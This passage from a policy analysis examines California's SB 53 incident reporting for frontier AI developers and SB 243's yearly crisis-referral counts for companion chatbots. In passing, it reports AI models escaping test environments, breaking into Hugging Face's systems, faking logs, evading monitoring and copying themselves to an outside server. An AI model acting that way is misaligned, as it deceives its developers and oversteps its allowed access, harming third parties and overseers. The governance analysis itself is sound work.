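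On the evidence now public, the first three conditions were probably met and the fourth could be argued either way. Snow's conclusion is defensible but less obvious than it looked in August. OpenAI had linked the attack to its models by 21 July at the latest. If it also knew about the faked logs by then, and if the clause applied, its 15 days to report ended on 5 August, five days before the hearing and three weeks before outsiders published the evidence. In practice, OpenAI had to judge the question alone, on facts that OES did not have. Arnold and Llerena object to this design in general, because a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or showed greater danger until somebody has investigated it, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

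The case for reporting Anthropic's incidents is weaker. Its models were told they were in a simulation, and in most cases they believed it. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Two older models carried on after gathering evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest one stopped. Carrying on was reckless toward a third party, but it was not deception of the developer. The other three categories do not apply because nobody was injured.

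### Wiener's criticism and the defense of the law

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended the law in July. He told KQED that it was still strong, that he had worked with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign," and that the work was not finished. By September he was comparing it unfavorably with SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it gave the state several "pathways" to act, and that events had vindicated the people critics had called "doomers."

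SB 1047 would also have required yearly third-party audits, which SB 53 does not. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that mandatory audits and further duties could have helped prevent such incidents. That is plausible but hard to establish afterward. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, but the audit might also have taken place months before OpenAI built that environment. Audits would at least have made the state less dependent on the company's goodwill. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI decided which questions they could pursue.

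Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, both members of Congress, said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued that regulation should come from the federal government. Ziosi and colleagues, who see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence, defend it as a critical first step.

The July events count against that defense, at least for incident reporting. They were the kind of evidence policymakers needed, and the public learned of them from a victim and from companies that chose to speak. The summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send OES might also include such information, since a thorough assessment at OpenAI after July would be hard to write without mentioning the escape. But these summaries cover the company's own assessment of risk and need not describe any particular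 event.

### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. Besides the trigger for break-ins into other companies' systems, the team wanted the law to make developers monitor frontier models for such incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

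The request also covered monitoring, which matters because a company that does not monitor its tests may never discover that it has something to report. Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched old records. But the request's emphasis on unreleased models slightly misplaces the gap in the law. SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was publicly available. OpenAI had no clear duty to report mainly because the attack injured nobody. Of the request's proposals, the reporting trigger for break-ins would do the most to close that gap, since it would apply regardless of injury.

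OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and some observers doubted its motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that monitoring staff and technology would cost smaller developers proportionately more and could form a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI had made much the same point in 2025, when it warned Newsom that young companies often could not absorb compliance costs. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary. His objection applies more to continuous monitoring and stronger security than to reporting, since a short notice to OES after a break-in costs little.

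Calvin welcomed the proposal despite finding OpenAI's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny." He wrote that policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release, and that it helps when OpenAI says so. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models this way if the amendments failed.

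### The executive order and the November recommendations

Newsom's executive order of 18 September told state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described it as reviving parts of SB 1047. The order also convened experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws and explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. It did not change what counts as a critical safety incident.

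The order also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to certify the first category of organization, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The same article shows how hard independence may be to achieve. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 worth of access to AI models that OpenAI provided free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one of the attacking models.

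On 18 November the Government Operations Agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency also consulted OES, so the office that had placed the OpenAI event below the threshold helped shape the proposals that followed. The Governor of California's announcement lists these main recommendations:

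- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and deployment.
- It should expand safety incident reporting.
- Companies should develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

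The announcement's reporting proposal does not specify which new events companies would report, whether injury would still matter for most categories, or how soon a report would be due. These details would determine whether a company had to report a repeat of the July attack to OES. If the Legislature only lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 casualties to 10, it would still be unclear whether OpenAI had to report such an attack. A requirement to report any unauthorized entry into another company's systems would clearly cover it, along with incidents like Anthropic's three cases.

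GovAI, an AI governance research organization, makes more specific recommendations in its September brief. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on what data developers must preserve, and legal protection, on a trial basis, for companies that report early and candidly. The reporting changes would bring the Hugging Face attack within the law, and independent investigations would address the limits that OpenAI placed on METR. The state's call for independent testing overlaps with these recommendations but does not replace them, because testing a model cannot investigate incidents that happen after the test.

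The November report contains only recommendations, including one for the shutdown power emphasized in headlines such as LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). SB 813 and AB 1405 are already law, but they deal with verifiers and auditors and don't change SB 53's reporting categories. New reporting duties would require legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has pledged to move quickly on it, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

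None of the proposals in the governor's list concerns harm to chatbot users. The announcement mentions children and companion chatbots only among the subjects that California law already covers. The proposed baseline standards could affect some chatbot companies, but their scope is unclear. The governor's list applies them to "all AI companies," while Newsroom America says they apply to all AI developers. The narrower wording could leave out a small companion app that rents its model from another company. Under either wording, the state has proposed wider reporting in response to models that escaped their tests, but the listed proposals would not change SB 243's yearly count of crisis referrals.

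## What SB 243's count of crisis referrals measures

Each annual report under SB 243 will contain one number, the operator's total crisis referrals, and a description of its protocols. The total rises with the number of users in distress, but it also depends on how well the operator's software recognizes distress, how often it repeats a referral, and how the operator counts them. An operator with good safeguards may therefore report far more referrals than one with poor safeguards.

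### From a conversation to the yearly total

Section 22602 of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the official text of SB 243, requires a companion chatbot operator's protocol to provide "a notification to the user that refers the user to crisis service providers" if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The law does not define suicidal ideation, but clinicians use the term for any thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a definite plan. A user's message that she wishes she were dead should therefore trigger a notice.

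The operator's software has to detect the message before it can respond. Anthropic said in December 2025 that a classifier, a small AI model separate from its chatbot Claude, scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, a banner directs the user to a helpline, a trained person to chat with or resources in the user's country. OpenAI's announcement of a feature for alerting a trusted contact shows a similar message in ChatGPT, headed "Help is available", with details of the 988 crisis line.

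The operator must then log the notice, because section 22603 requires it to report the "number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the preceding calendar year. The first reports, due from July 2027, will cover 2026. An operator that kept no log in 2026 will have to reconstruct the figure from stored conversations, if it still has them.

Alongside the total, the operator must describe its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users, and its protocols for prohibiting "a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". The Legislature probably meant responses that encourage or assist suicide. Read literally, the words would also stop a chatbot from asking a user whether she is safe, yet suicide-prevention training teaches laypeople to ask directly about suicide. The report must contain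 only the total and these descriptions, with no identifiers or personal information about users.

### What the law leaves operators to decide

SB 243 sets no rule for repeated notices to one user. If a user turns down help and keeps talking about death, a chatbot might mention a hotline once or ten times. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chatbots differ in this, using 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each referral, up to ten times, until the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. After the first referral, Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the recommendation an average of 0.01 times and Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.94 times. The same script would therefore produce about one referral per conversation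 from Claude and about 11 from Gemini.

The gap in reported totals could be smaller. The researchers counted any recommendation to contact a person or service, including a friend, whereas SB 243 counts only referrals to crisis services. They also tested the models without the banners that consumer apps add. If a banner reappears with every worrying message, a Claude user might receive many notices even after the model stops mentioning hotlines.

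Section 22603 also doesn't limit the count to users in California. It refers to every notice the operator has issued under section 22602, so a worldwide total fits the wording better than a Californian one. If 2% of an operator's users live in California, the worldwide total could be about 50 times the Californian one. A Californian total would be more useful to a state office, but operators would have to work out where each user was.

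It is also unclear what counts as a notice. According to Anthropic's help page on crisis support, Claude may show crisis resources in a banner or in its own replies. If both appear at once, an operator could count one notice or two. An operator that logs only banners would miss any hotline numbers its chatbot gives in conversation, and would have to search the chatbot's replies to find them.

Some notices may not belong in the total. Anthropic explains in its protocol for suicide and self-harm that its banner also appears when a user wants to help someone else in distress or is working on fiction about suicide. A novelist drafting a death scene has not expressed suicidal thoughts, so the law probably does not require that banner, and a strict count would leave it out. But an operator cannot distinguish such banners from those shown to users in crisis unless it logs why each one appeared.

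Adam's Law, according to the text on GovBuddy, requires operators that allow child users to give those users "a clear referral to an appropriate crisis service" from July 2027. These referrals probably still count under SB 243, since section 22602 covers users of every age and one notice can satisfy both laws. But some operators might leave them out, arguing that they issue them under the new law. Those operators' totals would then drop in the middle of 2027 for a purely legal reason.

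Section 22603 also requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." This fits awkwardly with the rest of the section, because the report doesn't include how much suicidal ideation an operator measures. A July 2025 draft would have made operators report how often it occurred, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the final law, the requirement to use evidence-based methods presumably applies to the detector that triggers the notices.

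The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that SB 243 gives no guidance on suitable methods. Nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal content and refer users to help, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, and none of their laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

A strict reading of "evidence-based" would require operators to test their detectors against clinical judgment. Clinicians could grade a sample of conversations on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which runs from a wish to be dead up to an intent to act on a plan, and the operator could calculate what share of the conversations at each grade its detector caught. A lenient reading would accept expert advice and good intentions. Anthropic's protocol has a section on evidence-based methods that cites in-house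 expertise, outside partners and established frameworks, but it gives no detection rate.

### A safeguard in use, not an injury

SB 243's count goes up when a safeguard operates, whereas SB 53's reporting duty mostly begins when somebody suffers harm. The number of crisis referrals would rise with the number of users in crisis, but also with the number of chatbots that have the safeguard and the number of false alarms. A crisis on a chatbot without the safeguard would add nothing to the count, even if the user came to harm.

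An operator reports one referral if a user sees one notice, ignores it and dies, but none if its chatbot never recognizes her distress and she dies. The second operator has the lower total even though it offered her no help. Similarly, a rising total could mean that more users are in danger or that more of the users in danger are receiving a hotline number.

A referral also doesn't show that the user got help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research for Crisis Text Line, one of the services that such notices recommend. It cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. Chatbots had referred these adults to a crisis line, but none reported using one, and some found the referral distressing. The reviewers found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend, or on what happens to those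 who do.

### What companies have published

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The Decoder, a technology news site, applied the first figure to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week.

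ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share stayed at 0.15%, about 1.35 million of them showed these signs each week. One notice per person per week would total roughly 70 million notices a year worldwide. If 2% of those notices went to people in California, the state's share would be 1.4 million. Neither figure is a forecast of what OpenAI will report. The same person may show signs in many weeks, and SB 243 covers self-harm and milder suicidal thoughts as well as planning and intent. But the gap between the two figures shows how much the count depends on whether an operator includes users outside the state.

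The 0.15% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable because its tools keep changing. It also accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations, and false alarms can greatly change SB 243's totals.

### A worked count for two operators

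If each flagged conversation produces one notice, a simple formula gives the expected total:

*expected referrals = at-risk conversations × detection rate + other conversations × false-alarm rate*

The detection rate is the share of at-risk conversations in which the software issues a notice, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other conversations in which it issues one.

Suppose two operators each host 10 million conversations a year, and 0.1% of those conversations are at-risk. That rate is a round figure between OpenAI's percentages for users and for messages, since OpenAI's figures don't cover conversations. Each operator then has 10,000 at-risk conversations and 9,990,000 others. The careful operator's detector catches 95% of the at-risk conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The careless operator's detector, which reacts only to a few obvious phrases, catches 40%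 of the at-risk conversations and wrongly flags 0.02% of the rest.

| | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations with a notice | 9,500 | 4,000 |
| At-risk conversations missed | 500 | 6,000 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| **Total referrals reported** | **19,490** | **5,998** |

The careful operator misses a twelfth as many at-risk conversations as the other but reports more than three times as many referrals. OSP would receive only the bottom row, and a journalist who ranked the two companies by it might well conclude that the careful one had the more dangerous product.

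Slightly more than half of the careful operator's notices are false alarms, compared with a third of the careless operator's. This is a reasonable tradeoff for the careful operator's higher detection rate, because a missed crisis may end in a death, which is worse than the irritation or occasional upset an unnecessary banner may cause.

However, an operator can report a high total without being careful. A third operator of the same size might catch only 40% of at-risk conversations and wrongly flag 0.3% of the others. It would miss as many crises as the careless operator but report 33,970 referrals, the most of the three. Repeated notices can also change the ranking. If the careless operator's chatbot issued an average of five notices in each flagged conversation, the operator's total would be 29,990, well above the careful operator's.

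### How reliably chatbots recognize risk and refer users

Nobody outside the companies knows the true detection rates. Zuromski and colleagues describe research on real-time detection of suicide risk in deployed consumer chatbots as "virtually nonexistent". Researchers instead send scripted messages to chatbots and assess the replies, which gives some idea of how widely detection rates might differ.

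*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash et al., 2025) reported the largest gap. The study tested 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, including 15 companions and ten general assistants. An investigator played a teenager in three emergencies with each chatbot, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use, for a total of 75 conversations. Two pediatricians assessed the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had written them. General assistants referred the teenager to a specific resource in 73.3% of conversations, and companion chatbots did so in 11.1% (five of 45).

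If those rates held for suicidal users, 1,000 crises would produce about 733 referrals on a general assistant and 111 on a companion app. Operators of companion apps, the products that prompted SB 243, could then report the fewest referrals per crisis. The study is small, though, and only a third of its conversations were about suicide. The researchers also finished their analysis in July 2025, before SB 243 became law, and operators may have improved their products since.

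*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found similar weaknesses. Only three of seven chatbots gave a specific phone number in a crisis scenario. Claude and a Character.AI chatbot did so two messages after the user indicated suicidal thoughts, while Gemini mentioned the national hotline several times.

Nepal and colleagues found much better first responses in September 2026. All 2,550 of their conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the chatbot's first reply. Nearly all first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement, but the test was easier because the simulated user stated her suicidal thoughts explicitly and could try up to five different openings. The researchers also tested general-purpose models through a programming interface, not companion apps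 with invented characters, so their results do not show that companion apps now respond as well.

Chatbots have more trouble with indirect signs. In a study described by Zuromski and colleagues, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to messages such as a mention of a lost job followed by a question hinting at a suicide method. They also struggled when a simulated teenager spread warning signs over several messages, which is how many adolescents talk about suicide. Anthropic's tests show a similar drop in longer exchanges. Its three newest models at the end of 2025 responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single messages that involved clear risk. In conversations of several turns, the two models for which it gave results responded appropriately in 86% and 78% of scenarios. These figures measure the quality of the replies, not how often Anthropic's banner appears.

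The number of referrals is also a poor measure of the quality of a chatbot's support. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help most persistently, but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral after a refusal but asked about safety in nearly every reply. When chatbots in the study urged a reluctant user to seek help, they asked what was stopping her in only 2% of replies. The researchers consider it an open question how persistent a chatbot should be.

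### Which denominators would make totals comparable

Dividing each total by the number of users would adjust for an operator's size. Suppose the careful operator in the worked example has a million users and the careless one has 200,000, each of whom has far more conversations. The careful operator then reports 1,949 referrals per 100,000 users and the careless one 2,999. Dividing by conversations instead reverses the order: the careful operator reports about 195 referrals per 100,000 conversations and the careless one 60. Even these rates aren't comparable if one app starts a new conversation every day and another keeps a single conversation open for months.

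Both denominators would help a reader judge the scale of a total, but neither would show that the careless operator misses 60% of its at-risk conversations. OSP would need the detection rate to see that. SB 243 makes even the simpler denominators hard to obtain, because it restricts the report to listed items, which do not include the number of users. An operator could still publish that number elsewhere.

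AB 1988, the 2026 bill that used SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, would have provided some of the missing information. Under the text on GovBuddy, it would have required operators to report to OSP, starting in 2028, all the "credible crisis expressions" they detected, meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Comparing detections with referral notices would show whether an operator acts on the crises it finds, but not how many it misses. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where the last scheduled hearing was canceled at its author's request in June 2026.

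Finding the missed cases takes a lot of work. The careful operator has 500 of them among almost ten million conversations without a notice, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 of those conversations at random to find one. For the careless operator, the figure is about 1,700. Each review would also expose private conversations, most of them harmless. Scripted tests like the one by Nepal and colleagues take far less work and measure the detection rate for known messages, but they cannot fully reproduce how real people express distress.

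Confirmed outcomes would be the most informative denominator but the hardest to collect. An operator could count how many people tap the hotline link in a banner without recording who they are, but it usually cannot know whether they called, whether the call helped or whether they later hurt themselves. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require an operator to keep relevant records for at least three years if it has warned a parent of an imminent threat, or if it knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The law does not add these outcomes to the SB 243 report.

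### The case for the count

The count's simplicity is also its main advantage. Once an operator has a banner and a log, the yearly total takes almost no work to produce, which matters because the law applies even to companies with five employees. Nobody has to decide whether a chatbot caused a death or whether an episode materially increased a risk, so the total is less open to dispute than whether something was a critical safety incident under SB 53.

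Reporting only a total also poses very little risk to users' privacy. To measure outcomes, operators or the state would have to track people after a crisis and match their conversations with medical or death records. Some users would stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew this, and might not confide in anyone else.

The reporting duty forces operators to keep logs, and even a crude total can reveal a protocol that does not work. In the worked example, a detector that caught only 1% of at-risk conversations and never raised a false alarm would still produce about 100 notices a year. If an operator of that size reported zero, its safeguard or its log would almost certainly have failed. A very small app could truthfully report zero, so the check works only for operators with many users.

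Changes over time within one operator are easier to interpret than differences between operators, because the product and the counting rules may stay roughly the same. If a software update cuts the careful operator's detection rate from 95% to 60%, its total falls from 19,490 to 15,990. If the update instead halves false alarms and leaves the detection rate unchanged, the total falls further, to 14,495. A large change is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether users have become safer.

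Frequent updates to the models make such comparisons harder. Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version kept recommending outside help through fewer refusals from the user. For the two OpenAI pairs, the average number of refusals fell by about half. An operator that counts every referral in a chatbot's replies could therefore report a sharp drop after an update, even if its users were just as distressed as before.

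The protocol descriptions could solve part of this problem, since SB 243 does not limit how detailed they can be. An operator could explain in them whether it counts repeats, banners and users outside California, and when it last changed its detector. It could also run the old and new detectors on the same month of conversations and describe the difference, so readers could tell how much of a change in the total came from the new detector.

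## Where the reports go, who can read them and how the duties are enforced

After the first chatbot reports arrive in 2027, anyone will be able to look up referral totals on OSP's website. Only officials can read the incident reports that frontier developers send to OES, but the public will get an anonymized summary once a year. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident. SB 243 relies mainly on lawsuits by people injured by a violation, and a missing report seems unlikely to injure anyone.

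### From discovery to the portal

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 does not define discovery. Suppose an engineer learns on 1 June that her company lost control of a model and that somebody was injured as a result, and the company's lawyers conclude on 20 June that this was a critical safety incident. If discovery means learning the facts, the report is due on 16 June. If it means recognizing that they meet the legal definition, the report is due on 5 July. The first reading seems better, because the second would let a company delay its report by putting off its legal review.

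A developer that learns an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. For example, if a model has shut down one hospital's computers, killing a patient, and is breaking into a second hospital's, the developer might call the FBI, the local police or both. SB 53 does not name OES as a recipient of this warning, so OES could hear about an emergency two weeks after the police do.

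The two deadlines can start on different days. A developer that discovers an incident on 1 March, and realizes on 10 March that more people are in danger, has 24 hours from then to warn the authorities and until 16 March to report to OES. The developer probably has to do both, because OES could not otherwise count the most serious incidents in its yearly summary. But the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that an urgent warning replaces the later report.

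The California Legislature told OES to set up a reporting mechanism that covers four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

This list leaves out the name of the model, the number of people hurt, any technical evidence and any steps the developer has taken to prevent a repeat. OES may be free to ask for more, but it is unclear whether a developer would have to answer. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report, but has no express duty to. If it reports two injuries in the first week and learns a month later that there were 30, OES might find out about the other 28 from news reports rather than from the developer.

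Developers submit reports through a secure online portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of OES that the state created in 2015 to coordinate its defenses against cyberattacks. Members of the public can also use the portal to submit reports confidentially, according to its web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. OES must review developers' reports but may decide whether to review those from the public. For example, an engineer at Hugging Face could have reported the July attack through the portal, but OES would not have had to review the report.

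### Who can read an SB 53 report

| Document | Recipient | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | OES | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, if OES or the attorney general passes it on |
| Safety employee's report of a danger or violation | Attorney general, among others | The same officials, on the same condition |
| Summary of risk from internal use of models | OES | OES staff with a specific need to know |
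| OES's yearly summary of incidents | Legislature and governor | Probably the public |

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request documents from a state agency, but SB 53 exempts the first three kinds of document in the table. The California Legislature explained that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". That worry is sensible for, say, a report on how a model evaded monitoring software that other companies still use. But the exemption has no end date, so it also covers a ten-year-old report about a flaw that everyone has since fixed. The developer may still publish its own report.

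CalMatters reported that OES will share incident reports with legislators and the governor. SB 53 permits this but does not require it, so a legislator has no right under the law to see a particular report. Before passing a report on, OES or the attorney general must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The list of permitted recipients omits local police and companies whose systems a model has entered, and it does not clearly include other states. LaRoche notes that New York and Illinois now also require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities, so those two states will receive some reports directly.

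Large developers normally send OES a summary of risk from internal use every three months. These summaries are the most secret of the documents and could be the most informative. They cover models that a company uses itself, possibly long before release. OES must limit access to staff who need the information and protect it from intruders. SB 53's sharing clause mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries, and the yearly public accounting covers only incidents, so legislators have no clear way to obtain them.

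SB 53 sets no minimum content for the summaries, and OES cannot independently check what developers write in them. In its September executive order, California directed the Government Operations Agency to study whether independent organizations should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that frontier companies must file. It also asked the agency to consider placing such organizations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits. Either change would require new legislation.

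### The summary due on 1 January 2027

OES has not yet published its first summary of critical safety incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official list of reports that agencies must send the Legislature, lists the summary as due on 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The entry has a column for a link to each report, which suggests that the public will be able to read them, although SB 53 only requires OES to send them to the Legislature and the governor. The attorney general must also report each year, starting on the same date, on disclosures from employees who work on safety.

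OES must anonymize and aggregate the information, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as CalMatters pointed out. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may still be able to identify the one involved. For example, if the summary counts one incident, in which a robot injured a warehouse worker, and the press has covered only one such accident, readers could work out the name. OES could prevent this by giving less detail, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A summary that gave little more than a count would probably comply.

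The summary covers critical safety incidents that OES has reviewed, so it may exclude events that developers reported voluntarily but that did not meet the definition. OES concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet it. The first summary could therefore accurately list zero incidents for 2026, even if OpenAI reported the attack.

### If a federal rule replaces the California report

SB 53 allows OES to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of California's. OES would first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The designated rule must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer could then declare to OES that it will follow the federal rule, and it would comply with California's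 incident reporting section as long as it does so.

The federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California. If OES designated a rule that required incident reports to go to a federal agency, and every developer chose to follow it, OES might receive no incident reports from developers. It would then have little to include in its yearly summary unless the federal agency shared its information. Developers would still have to submit the internal-use summaries, because a different section of the law requires them.

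Designation would also make voluntary federal guidance binding on any company that opted in, since failing to meet the designated standard violates SB 53. OES must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, for example because the federal government has weakened it.

No OES designation is publicly known so far. The disclosure process that the White House's AI task force is designing could become a candidate if it results in a written standard. But a federal process that covered only break-ins at other companies would not be equivalent, because it would miss other incidents, such as a worker's injury caused by a model that nobody could stop.

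### The yearly chatbot report

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* requires operators under SB 243 to report annually "beginning July 1, 2027" but sets no filing deadline. An operator that files in the second half of 2027 must give its count for 2026, the preceding calendar year. One that waits until January 2028 could argue that the preceding year is now 2027, and never report the 2026 count. The more natural reading is that the first report is due on 1 July 2027 and later ones on the same date each year. OSP could discourage late filing by announcing that it reads the law this way.

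OSP must post data from the reports on its website. The reports may not contain identifiers or personal information about users, so the office has nothing about them to remove before posting. SB 243 does not require it to conceal operators' names, so readers should be able to see which company reported which total. The law sets no deadline for posting and leaves "data" vague. The term surely covers the number of referrals but may not cover the descriptions of an operator's protocols. A journalist could probably obtain those descriptions with a records request, because SB 243 has no exemption like the one in SB 53, although an operator might object that they reveal trade secrets.

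OSP is a public health office and does not regulate technology. A 2020 law, AB 2112, authorized the Department of Public Health to create it. Its work includes advising state and local partners on suicide prevention, sharing data to guide their efforts, and reporting on progress in reducing suicide rates. Publishing referral totals fits that role reasonably well, but judging whether a classifier catches enough at-risk conversations would require different expertise.

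### What the two offices can do with a report

OES can review an incident report, forward it to the officials in the table and include it in the yearly summary. SB 53 does not expressly authorize OES to demand a developer's logs, interview its engineers or inspect its offices. LawAI concludes that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. A developer could therefore report a serious incident on time and keep using the model as before, without OES ordering it to stop.

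OES's ability to share reports partly makes up for this. If a model-controlled robot broke a worker's arm, OES could send the report to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, which can investigate accidents and order an employer to fix hazards. It could send a report of a cyberattack to federal investigators. But these agencies would act under their own laws, and some AI incidents have no obvious agency to handle them. One example might be a model that forged its logs and copied itself to an outside server without hurting anyone.

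OES can currently only ask a developer to switch off a model. The most direct change proposed in the state's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Nick Maduros, head of the Government Operations Agency, said recent events had made the need for more oversight and transparency urgent, according to the Governor of California.

Section 22603 gives the Office of Suicide Prevention (OSP) no power to audit an operator's referral count, order an operator to improve its protocol or fine anyone. OSP also cannot use the report to collect user numbers or detection rates. If an operator with millions of users reported zero referrals, OSP could post that figure and ask the operator about it.

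Neither law creates a register of the companies that have to report. The Office of Emergency Services can guess who most of the frontier developers are, because there are only a few and the large ones have to publish frameworks. The lack of a register matters more for the Office of Suicide Prevention, because SB 243 covers any operator with a user in California. The office would have to search app stores to find out which operators had failed to file.

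### Staff, money and triage

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies that carry it out and their resources. The governor's 2026–27 budget included $3 billion and 1,914 positions for OES, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). About $2.4 billion of that was for special programs and grants, including disaster funding. These totals cover the whole office and do not show how many people read AI incident reports.

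In an analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the California Legislature estimated that the bill would cost the Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would have covered outside consultants and eight positions, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists. The staff would have reviewed incident reports, investigated violations and enforced the law. The final bill gave the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so the two agencies now share this work and each needs some expertise in AI. LawAI recommends that they collaborate closely.

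OES now employs at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who contributed to the November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 while at the University of Oxford. The study's other contributors and advisers include people who have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose reports OES may have to assess.

In that study, Ziosi and colleagues describe triage, the sorting of incident information by urgency, as an early design choice that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Their other examples include which companies the rules should cover and how detailed safety frameworks should be. SB 53 contains one crude triage rule, which requires OES to review developers' reports but lets it ignore the public's.

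That rule may save less work than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that OES receives three reports from developers in a year and 2,000 from the public, most of them complaints about wrong answers from chatbots. At 15 minutes each, reading all the public reports would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one employee's working year. That time would be well spent if even one report came from a company whose systems an AI agent had entered. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, so outsiders can sometimes report an incident sooner than the developer.

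Sorting the serious reports is harder. An official who receives a developer's short statement needs to know whether the danger is continuing and whether other companies' models might behave the same way, but the four required items include neither. OES could add both questions to its form without a new law, though developers might decline to answer. OES can check an incident report only against evidence that somebody chooses to give it, although Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as empowering government bodies to check what companies tell them.

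### Penalties under SB 53
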